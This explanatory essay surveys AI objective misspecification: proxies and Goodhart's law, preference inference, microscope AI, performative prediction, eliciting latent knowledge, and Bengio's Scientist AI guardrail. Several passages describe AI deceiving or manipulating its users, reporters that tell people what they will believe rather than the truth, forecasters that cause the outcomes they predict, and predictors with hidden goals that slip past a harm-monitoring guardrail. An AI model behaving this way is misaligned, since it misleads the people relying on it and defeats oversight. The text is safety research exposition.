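*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more ordinary error, in which the designer mistakenly rewards an intermediate goal as well as the final one. In its example, an agent passes through the intermediate goal to reach the final goal, where it earns a large reward, and then spends a very long time in a state that gives almost no reward. If the designer gives the intermediate goal a twentieth of the final reward, the agent earns the most by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

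Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. How much worse the measure gets depends partly on the size of the rare, extreme errors. Suppose a score is the sum of true merit and error, and someone picks the candidates with the highest scores. Those candidates are good if extreme merit is more common than extreme error, but if extreme error is more common, the top scores increasingly reflect error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that selecting more strictly can then become useless, and in some cases harmful.

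### Holding back and checking in

In one of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy gives true utility for those levels. If a = 2, b = 5 and three units are unspent, the robot could raise a to 5, which increases utility from 3.65 to 4.47, and would then have to stop. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot must avoid changing attributes that nobody managed to list.

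The other remedy is for the person to step in at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This does nothing against a robot that might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, since the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only to pay for gains on the proxy. The person gives it the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the cost:

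sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the square-root example, the sensitivity of a is 1/(2√a). At a = 1 and b = 9, the sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.17, so the person should ask for more a. At a = b = 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop. The guarantee covers only states near the one where the person chose the proxy, so the robot has to work slowly enough for people to react.

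The two remedies work best together. In each round the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this reaches the best possible state if each attribute has diminishing returns and costs do not diminish. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

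Neth's alternative requires less of people, who only need to notice whether life as a whole is getting better or worse, stop the optimisation when it gets worse, and look for a better proxy. This may never reach the best state, and it fails if people notice the decline too late or cannot switch the system off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also formally supports restraint. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But a proxy that contains little information can still improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

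### Learning what people want from what they do

With reward inference, people need not write an objective at all. The main obstacle is that behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

p(R) = π

The reward function, R, scores how much a person wants each outcome. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and bad habits. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the other two.

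For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. For example, a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone does not rule out any account of what a person wants.

It cannot even distinguish a preference from its opposite. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of it. Then

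−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but is very bad at losing. Watching more games would not help an observer tell them apart, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict every move. A system that acted on the wrong reward function could do serious damage. Whatever the system does, at least one reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

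Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, some absurd accounts of a person's behavior are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and in another, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment. A few lines of code can build either account from the person's policy, and no account can be much shorter, because every account must contain enough information to reproduce that policy. Reversing a sensible account adds only a couple of minus signs to its program.

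Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one.

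They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what mistakes they make, which cannot be learned from observation alone. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, since their judgements of what others want often agree. So reward inference is not hopeless, but someone has to choose the assumptions.

A small example shows how much depends on them. Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit 80 percent of the time, and an observer uses the model

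log(p / (1 − p)) = preference for cake + pull of temptation

where p is the chance of choosing cake. The left side equals 1.39. An observer who assumes that temptation has no effect infers a preference of 1.39 for cake. One who assumes that temptation adds 2 infers −0.61, which is a preference for fruit.

| Assumed pull of temptation | Inferred preference for cake | Predicted cake choices at the table | Predicted cake choices a day ahead, without temptation |
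|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 80% | 35% |

Both models predict the person's choices at the table equally well, but a system that stocks the kitchen to suit the person would buy cake under one model and fruit under the other. Asking the person to order a day ahead would distinguish the models, just as Mendel's extra cross distinguished his theory from the coins. But if the person ordered fruit, they might prefer it, or they might love cake and be embarrassed to order it in advance. The observer still has to assume that one of the two choices shows what the person really wants.

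*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds such assumptions into the inference. Its model allows for false beliefs and a tendency to give in to rewards that are close at hand, and infers these together with the person's preferences. In simple grid worlds, a few actions often fitted several sets of preferences, and the model could then produce the same range of explanations as human observers. The model still depends on its builders listing the right kinds of mistake.

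Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the assumptions can be before the inferred preferences become inaccurate. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are false in most applications, and aims to identify exactly which errors each model can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that a very wide class of models cannot guarantee accurate inference even when the error is arbitrarily small. The error can be in the observed behaviour, in how actions change the world, or in the discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

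A small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward now and a different reward 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward keeps 37 percent of its value, so the person must want it 2.7 times as much as the immediate one. With a factor of 0.98, it keeps 13 percent, so the person must want it 7.5 times as much. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that a nearly correct model of behaviour isn't enough to make the inferred preferences trustworthy, though the results concern guarantees and don't show that inference fails in every application.

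### Predicting clicks while hoping for preferences

Many systems predict behaviour without inferring the state of mind behind it. *The Inversion Problem*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, describes algorithms that predict something other than what their designers want. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to learn what users prefer, and people sometimes click mindlessly. An algorithm trained to imitate a radiologist predicts the diagnosis the radiologist will give at that moment, but the hospital wants the one the radiologist would give after careful thought. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an "inversion problem" because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to state of mind.

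The usual test of accuracy can't reveal the problem. Suppose tired radiologists miss 15 percent of tumours at the end of a shift and those mistakes are in the training data. An algorithm that predicts the radiologists' readings perfectly will miss the same tumours, yet its measured error will be zero. Finding the fault requires another source of information, such as biopsies or a second reading by a rested doctor.

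Kleinberg and colleagues propose combining computer science with behavioural science, which has studied when people act against their own judgement. This would help supply what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, since a psychologist's account of fatigue or temptation is an assumption about the planner. However, there is no test of what someone really prefers that is comparable to checking a diagnosis with a biopsy.

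### When the missing part is understanding

Researchers who use a model to understand something face the same difficulty, because they can't write a loss function that measures understanding. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argue more generally that people need to see how a model works when they have stated the problem incompletely, so that a good score doesn't guarantee a good result. Some systems, such as those that sort post by postal code, don't need explaining, because mistakes have small consequences or because people have tested the system thoroughly in use.

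Incompleteness in this sense is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and allow for it, but nobody can calculate the effect of a consideration that was left out of the problem's formulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give scientific understanding as one example of incompleteness, since a scientist seeking knowledge cannot state in advance everything that would count as having it.

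On this view, an explanation lets people see the effects of a gap in an objective, as the asthma rule did with the pneumonia objective. But even a careful reader would miss a gap whose effects can't be read from the model.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton found that researchers used "interpretability" as if it were a mathematical term, although it had no agreed meaning, and that most interpretability techniques did not fit the pressing problems in practice. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) says it is still an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable, and proposes a theory to supply them.

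A formal definition of interpretability would have the same problem, because it could also leave out part of what people want. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that researchers should translate what people want from an explanation into a formal specification, but admits that nobody can readily prove the translation correct. For instance, a programmer might reward a model for using short rules, as a proxy for being easy to understand, but the asthma rule was short and still misleading. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is therefore a good reason to look inside models, but not a reason to trust an interpretability score.

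### A detector that measured the wrong thing

In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge asks whether the objectives scientists give machines match the purpose of the research. He distinguishes goals that researchers value for their own sake, such as truth, knowledge and understanding, from qualities they value as means to those goals, such as predictive accuracy and simplicity. Which goal takes priority depends on the research.

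Boge distinguishes two levels of misalignment. At level one, researchers knowingly give up the main goal and train a model for something else, as with AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes without explaining how proteins fold. Boge thinks this is tolerable because they know what they have given up, often gain other knowledge, and may later find clues inside the model. At level two, the objective doesn't match the goal and the researchers don't realise it. He thinks only this should worry people, since a system can appear to succeed for years while doing something else.

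His example of level two comes from particle physics. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider search the debris of collisions for signs of unknown particles. Nobody can describe such particles in advance, so some physicists train a network on ordinary debris and hope that it will flag anything unusual. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method.

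An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The one in this study compressed images of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, from 1,600 pixels to 32 numbers. The loss was the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. A network trained only on ordinary jets was supposed to rebuild those well and anything else badly, so a large loss would mark an anomaly.

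The team used simulated jets of two known kinds. Top jets come from the decay of the top quark, a heavy particle, and usually have three branches. QCD jets come from lighter quarks or from gluons, and most of their brightness is in a few central pixels. After training on 100,000 QCD jets, the network scored 91.2 percent at picking out top jets, on the same measure as in the pneumonia project, where guessing would give 50 percent. The result matched earlier studies that had made the method look promising.

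The team then trained the same network on top jets and used it to pick out QCD jets, which were now the anomalies. It scored 36.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. The network rebuilt the simpler QCD jets more easily, even though its training data had included none. Its loss mainly measured how complicated an image was, and in the original test the anomalies happened to be the complicated images.

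The squared error helps explain why. Rebuilding a pixel of brightness 0.5 as 0.4 adds 0.01 to the total, while completely missing a pixel of brightness 0.05 adds only 0.0025. So the network learned to rebuild the few brightest pixels and missed most of the dim ones, which hold much of the structure of a top jet. Even after about 100 passes through the data, it rebuilt the four brightest pixels of a sample jet very well but little else.

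Finke and colleagues tried two changes. They used a new loss that blurs both images before comparing them, so a bright spot one pixel out of place no longer counts as a complete miss. They also brightened dim pixels before training by taking the square root or fourth root of each pixel's brightness.

| Change to the method | Score at finding top jets | Score at finding QCD jets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 36.5% |
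| Blurred loss | 92.8% | 48.6% |
| Square root of brightness | 91.9% | 56.6% |
| Square root and blurred loss | 89.7% | 62.3% |
| Fourth root of brightness | 74.4% | 68.6% |

The squared-error loss, which Boge blames for the failure, seems to explain only part of it, since the table shows that changing the loss alone raised the swapped score to about the level of guessing. Finke and colleagues also blame the network's limited ability to rebuild images, and the images themselves, which are mostly empty and differ in complexity. With the fourth root, most of the improvement came from a new bias that made images with few lit pixels harder to rebuild, so the better scores did not mean that the network had learned what top jets look like. Simply counting lit pixels found QCD jets at least as well as any of the networks trained with the squared error.

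A more powerful network would not necessarily have solved the problem. Finke and colleagues point out that a perfect autoencoder would rebuild every image exactly, including the anomalies, so it would detect none of them. The loss was useful only while the network rebuilt anomalies worse than normal images.

The case supports Boge's view that a hidden mismatch can look like success. It also shows that a simple test can expose such a mismatch. Finke and colleagues recommend swapping the roles as a minimum check on any such detector, though passing would not prove that a detector can find every kind of anomaly. They could run the swap because they had simulations of both kinds of jet, but physicists looking for an unknown particle have no examples of it to test with.

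## Proposals to use AI for understanding instead of action

The flawed particle detector did no harm outside physics because its scores went to researchers who could test them before anyone acted on them. Some alignment researchers want to restrict powerful AI systems in the same way, so that the systems predict or explain and people decide what to do. A gap in a system's objective would then matter less than if the system acted on that objective directly, because people would still care about what the objective left out.

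### Microscope AI

In a proposal called microscope AI, researchers train a model to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to decide how to act. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post about the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. He wrote it after long discussions with Olah, who was leading a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks.

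Olah contrasts a microscope with an oracle, an AI system that people use to get answers to questions. Google Translate works like an oracle, since someone types in a sentence and gets a translation back. But to translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about both languages that no single translation reveals. A microscope would be an interface to all of that knowledge.

In a comment on the post, Olah credited the idea largely to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and the name to Nick Cammarata. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, had shown on a small scale how people might work with what a network has learned. Their example used a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. It represents a character by 40 numbers, from which it draws an image of 64 × 64 pixels. To build a tool that makes fonts bolder, they averaged the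 40 numbers over some bold fonts and again over some ordinary ones, and used the difference:

new font = old font + s × (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts)

Here, s controls how much bolder the font becomes. As the font gets bolder, the network lowers the bar of a capital A and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the hole in the letter open. A simple program that thickened every line would soon fill it in. Professional designers often make the same adjustments because they make the letter easier to read. Nobody programmed this rule into the network, and a person using the tool could notice it and learn it.

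The tool also shows why people would have to check what they find with it. Many of the network's fonts lacked the tail on the capital Q. In some similar models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training photographs were smiling. Carter and Nielsen write that people can often correct such biases once they know about them, but that it isn't clear how to make sure an audit finds them all.

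A model used as a microscope is also limited by its training data. If a network were trained only on Mendel's original cross, people could not learn from it whether hereditary factors or weighted coins had produced the seeds, however well they could interpret it.

### Systems that ignore the effects of their outputs

Steven Byrnes, who commented on Hubinger's post, thinks the main safety advantage of a microscope is that it does not model the effects of its own outputs. Deceiving or manipulating people requires choosing what to tell them based on how it will affect them, so a system that does not model those effects cannot deliberately deceive anyone, though its outputs can still be wrong.

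An agent, meaning a system that takes actions to reach a goal, can't have this safeguard because it has to predict the effects of its actions. A robot that vacuums a floor, for example, has to predict what its motors will do. An oracle could be built with or without the safeguard. If it chooses the answer that would bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth, it has to predict how the user will react. It could instead just report what its model of the world implies. Byrnes thinks people can ensure this second, safer design only by building the interface themselves, separately from training, so that training never shapes what the system shows them.

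This argument concerns how people use a model after training, but training might already have produced something dangerous. The commenter Ofer pointed out that a microscope needs training like any other predictor and is a microscope only because of how people use it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that nobody knew whether a safe training procedure existed. He had once half-joked about training a model on encrypted data in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and then digging it up to inspect it. Even then, he thought, an ambitious system with bad goals might have left something in its memory to manipulate the people who read it.

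That scenario assumes that training a model to predict can give it goals of its own. Nobody in the discussion showed this, but it is hard to rule out by inspecting the model. A model that predicts a strong chess player's moves well probably contains some way of searching for good moves. A model that predicts people and companies would need to represent a great deal of planning, and an inspector would have to tell whether the model was representing other people's plans or making its own.

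Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested giving the system almost no information about the world. Researchers could train it on an abstract game and study how it solves problems, and it would have too little data about people to manipulate them. Byrnes replied that such a system might be safer but would be far less useful, since it could not, for example, help anyone understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

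Olah's own claim is more modest. He thinks agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward, can go wrong in many more ways than models trained to predict.

### Competition from agents

Olah largely agreed with the most practical objection, that agents will probably be more useful and people will therefore choose them over microscopes. An agent can act immediately, while the owner of a microscope has to wait for people to inspect the model, understand it and reach a decision. He therefore put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before its release. He thought people might still adopt microscopes if machine learning researchers came to value understanding more than benchmark scores. A group of developers with a long lead over its rivals could also use the slower method for a while without losing that lead.

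The industry has since moved towards agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on systems that plan and act by themselves across almost all the tasks people can do. Microscope AI might still be good enough for a few important decisions that can wait a few weeks, such as which line of medical research to fund, but it would be no use for driving a car.

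A further objection is that people may not be able to understand what they find. Olah expects interpretability to vary with a model's ability. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat better ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused ones. Stronger models become easier to interpret again, as Olah had found with image networks, where InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. But he expects the improvement to stop at around human ability, after which the concepts would remain precise but become increasingly alien to people. If so, microscopes would work worst on the models that people could learn the most from.

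Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought the evidence for the optimistic part of this curve was weak. When researchers search widely for the images that most strongly activate an artificial neuron in an image network, they get bizarre pictures that look like nothing in particular, even though the network may appear to use human concepts. He added that concepts that are easy to understand can still be hard to find. Humans easily understand human concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

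Filan proposed the board game Go as a test. Programs stronger than the best human players had been public for a couple of years, and people had used them as oracles, learning a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But he knew of no new knowledge about Go that had come from looking inside the programs, though he wasn't sure how hard anyone had tried. Nobody even seemed to know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go where people could have checked. In chess, researchers have since taught grandmasters concepts taken from inside a chess network.

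### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world because people act on them. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. The pneumonia model's predictions would have become performative if hospitals had started sending patients home based on them.

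A bank run is a simple example. Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50 percent, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the true chance of failure is 5 percent. If the forecast is 50 percent or more, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance rises to 99 percent. When the forecast is p and the resulting chance of failure is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

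| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Two of these forecasts, 5 percent and 99 percent, are exactly right if the system publishes them. Perdomo and colleagues call such forecasts stable, because each is the best forecast for the situation it creates. But the 99 percent forecast has the smaller error, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. A system that maximised its accuracy and accounted for the effects of its forecasts would therefore cause the run.

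Accuracy can be a misspecified objective, because a system could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to forecast, which is not what people want when they ask for an accurate forecast. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares such a system to a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

Harm can also occur without any such calculation. Suppose the bank's forecaster is retrained each month on the previous month's outcomes. If its first forecast happens to be a 60 percent chance of failure, depositors withdraw their money, nearly all banks in this position fail, and the next forecast is close to 99 percent. If the first forecast is 40 percent, nearly all survive, and the next forecast is close to 5 percent. In both cases the records appear to confirm the model.

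Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam there, a jam may be likely only when the app predicts none. In that case, any forecast the app published would be inaccurate.

Bengio and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first is to train the system on a fixed set of data, so that its published answers never affect its training. The second is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the bank example, the only correct answer is then 5 percent, and publishing it does no damage. In the road example, the answer is a high chance of a jam, which stops being true when drivers read it. The second safeguard prevents the system from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, but people still have to work out what will happen once they publish the answer.

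### Getting a model to report what it knows

Even a model that has no influence on events may not give people the information they most want. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Their main example is a computer-controlled vault that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show. If thieves put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the model may predict the footage perfectly, and it may have to represent the fact that the diamond is gone to do so. The owner cares about the footage only as evidence of whether the diamond is still there.

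One could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the first model's internal state. People would watch footage, label each case "diamond present" or "diamond missing", and reward the reporter for matching the labels. But two different reporters would do well in this training. One puts the first model's information about the diamond into words, and the other predicts what a person who watched the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the person, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

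Training can favour the wrong reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a hidden trick fools them in ten. The truthful reporter's answers then differ from ten labels, while those of the reporter that imitates human belief match every label and get the lower loss. Removing those ten labels would only make the losses equal, and someone would have to know which ten to remove. The algorithm trained on tired radiologists' readings had the same fault, but a hospital could expose it with biopsies, whereas the worry here is about questions for which nobody has a comparable check.

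The same problem affects language models, which learn to predict text that people write. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans." The sentence shows only that someone wrote those words, which may be false. Asking the model to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because in human writing such requests are sometimes followed by lies or mistakes. Good calibration doesn't solve it either. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, and it can be perfectly calibrated about what people will write without reporting what is true.

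Their 2025 paper proposes to treat the truth of a statement as a latent variable, one of several possible causes of somebody writing it, along with the writer's aims and mistakes. The system would then use all its evidence to estimate the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), by much of the same team, develops this into a set of requirements for training data. In a process called contextualization, direct measurements, proved theorems and the results of running code enter the data as facts, while nearly everything else enters as a record that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time.

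This removes one reason for a model to imitate human belief, since the training data no longer present human claims as the correct answers. But Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve without providing a finished algorithm. They also accept that writing a statement in the form reserved for facts does not guarantee that the model will interpret it as being about the world. In the vault, "the camera recorded a diamond" is a true measurement, and the model could learn to answer questions about the diamond by predicting what the camera records. Only other evidence, such as a weight sensor or a later inspection, would push the model to distinguish the two, and a clever enough thief might fool those checks too.

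### The design of Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposal led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The 2025 paper describing it argues that, to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions.

The system has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Each theory gets a weight according to Bayes' rule:

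weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−L) × probability of the data if the theory is true

L is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The system then takes the weighted average of all the theories' answers. Suppose two theories are equally long and fit the data equally well, but one implies that a new drug is harmless and the other that it is deadly. Ordinary training might produce a model that assigns a high probability to either theory. The weighted average gives a 50 percent chance that the drug is deadly, which is a good reason not to use it.

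The system could also suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish the remaining theories. For Mendel's peas, it would suggest crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant. If that cross produced five seeds of each of the four types, the odds in favour of his theory over the weighted coins would rise by a factor of about 315. People could then run the experiment and add the results to the data.

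The paper describes Scientist AI as designed for understanding, but not every use of it would provide an explanation. People could read its theories, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be fairly easy to interpret because the system gives more weight to short ones. However, the inference machine would be a large neural network whose calculations would often remain opaque. Where no short theory works, a "theory" might consist of the parameters of another network.

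For dealing with dangerous AI, Bengio's team most stresses a predictive use of Scientist AI, as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how this might work when an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and fixed safety rules would then determine whether the patch can go ahead, needs a person's approval or has to be withheld.

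To use a guardrail, people must decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. The pneumonia project built that judgement into training with its thirtyfold penalty. By the 2025 paper's definition, a classifier trained with unequal penalties has a preference, which is a small step towards having goals. In Scientist AI, the predictor would report a neutral probability and a separate rule would apply the penalty. With a penalty of thirty, the rule would label patients low-risk only if their chance of dying was below 1 in 31, or about 3.2 percent. People can inspect and change such a rule more easily than a trained network, but they still have to write it and may leave out things they care about, as with any other objective.

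### What the safety argument proves

Bengio's team claims two kinds of guarantee. The first, from the 2025 paper, is that the trained system has less and less freedom to choose answers for their effects as it gets more computing power. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the way of weighting theories, and more computing power brings the system's answer closer to that probability. The team expects agents, by contrast, to become more dangerous as they become more capable.

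This guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power. A real system, like a human scientist, might never find the best theory. By early 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on theories that covered narrow subjects and were short enough for a fairly small network to generate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown how to scale up the methods.

The 2026 paper addresses systems that do not reach the limit. Its central requirement is consequence-invariance, meaning that nothing in training may depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. The predictor learns from a fixed data set and receives no reward for pleasing a user or changing an event. It can still forecast the effects of an answer if asked. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce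 a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely serious harm would be if it released the number and if it gave no answer.

The paper compares those two risks by their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In LawZero's example, the risk after release is 30 percent. If the risk without an answer were 1 percent, the difference would be about 3.7, and a system with a threshold of, say, 1 would refuse. If the risk without an answer were 25 percent, the difference would be only 0.25, and the same system would release the number. The guardrail limits how much risk the system adds, so it can allow an answer in a situation that is already very dangerous.

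The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a predictor whose answers would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. To get past the guardrail, the predictor would have to consistently underestimate the harm across many related questions. The authors argue that such coordinated errors are very rare among possible predictors, and that nothing in training favors them. If hiding a danger required forty answers to be wrong in a particular direction, and each independently had a one-half chance of being wrong in that direction, the probability that all forty were would be about one in a trillion.

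Real errors may not be independent, however. A neural network uses the same internal features for many answers, so one fault could bias all forty at once. The proof is more sophisticated than this calculation, but it also relies on assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and how training behaves, so confidence in its conclusion should depend on the evidence that real training meets them.

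Even if the assumptions hold, Bengio and colleagues claim only that the predictor is unlikely to develop harmful hidden goals. Their claim doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also measure danger by what the available evidence implies, which may differ from what is true. A predictor that had only the Pittsburgh records could endanger patients without having any hidden goal, by inferring from those records that people with asthma can safely go home.

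LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release for the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This fairly summarizes the argument about hidden goals, since the same training is meant to produce both accuracy and safety. The claim is less convincing for the system as a whole, because an accurate answer about a toxin is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, and a guardrail makes the system safer by withholding answers that some users need.

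### Objections to Scientist AI and its state in late 2026

One objection comes from work by Paul Christiano that the 2025 paper cites. Some theories that fit the data might contain an agent with its own agenda, which predicts accurately until it can gain from a false answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda would make a theory longer, and ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024. They say the agenda would also use computing power that the theory needs to predict well, but they add that this threat needs more research.

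However, the same penalty applies to true warnings. If the theory that a drug is deadly were ten bits longer than the theory that it is harmless, and both fitted the data equally well, the estimated chance of death would fall from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. The length of a theory also depends on the language used to express it. The same difficulty arises in Armstrong and Mindermann's results on human preferences, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the choice of language is an important open question.

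Other objections concern how people would use the system. Anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it will take laws and security measures as well as guardrails. Their later paper relies on ordinary code, which people can audit, to supply any planning the system needs. The complete system might then pursue a goal even if the predictor had none, and the theorem does not cover such systems. For reasons like this, *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one component among several and combines it with independent verification and controls on the running system.

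Cost and competition may matter as much as theory in determining whether these proposals are adopted. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard way of training the best models. In the long-term plan for Scientist AI, developers would train the system from scratch, without first training it to imitate human text as today's language models are. They would have to give up a method that works very well for one that nobody has tried at that scale. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids this problem, since companies could keep their agents and add a monitor. But the 2025 paper says that the monitor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so its developers would still have to keep up with the leading companies.

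Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany have also jointly committed up to $300 million, according to a Chinese-language release on PR Newswire. In the short term, the team plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails while it works towards the full design.

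When LawZero released the safety case in July 2026, it had proposed but not yet run experiments that could test the assumptions. One useful test would be to train many small predictors under the stated rules and count how often their errors about harm are consistent across related questions. If they often were, the argument that dangerous predictors are rare would be doubtful, whatever the theorem proves about predictors that meet its assumptions.

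## What researchers find inside accurate predictors

Microscope AI would work only if training a model to predict also taught it something about causes. Researchers can test this best where they already know the causes, and planetary motion is a good case because its history separates prediction from explanation. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that every planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

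F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, the law also covers falling objects and tides.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that matches Kepler at predicting orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned the bodies' positions at regular intervals into sequences of tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data.

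The network's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They retrained copies of the network on small new tasks and examined how the copies handled new cases. A small set of examples always fits many rules, so any model has to favour some rules over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules based on masses, positions and velocities.

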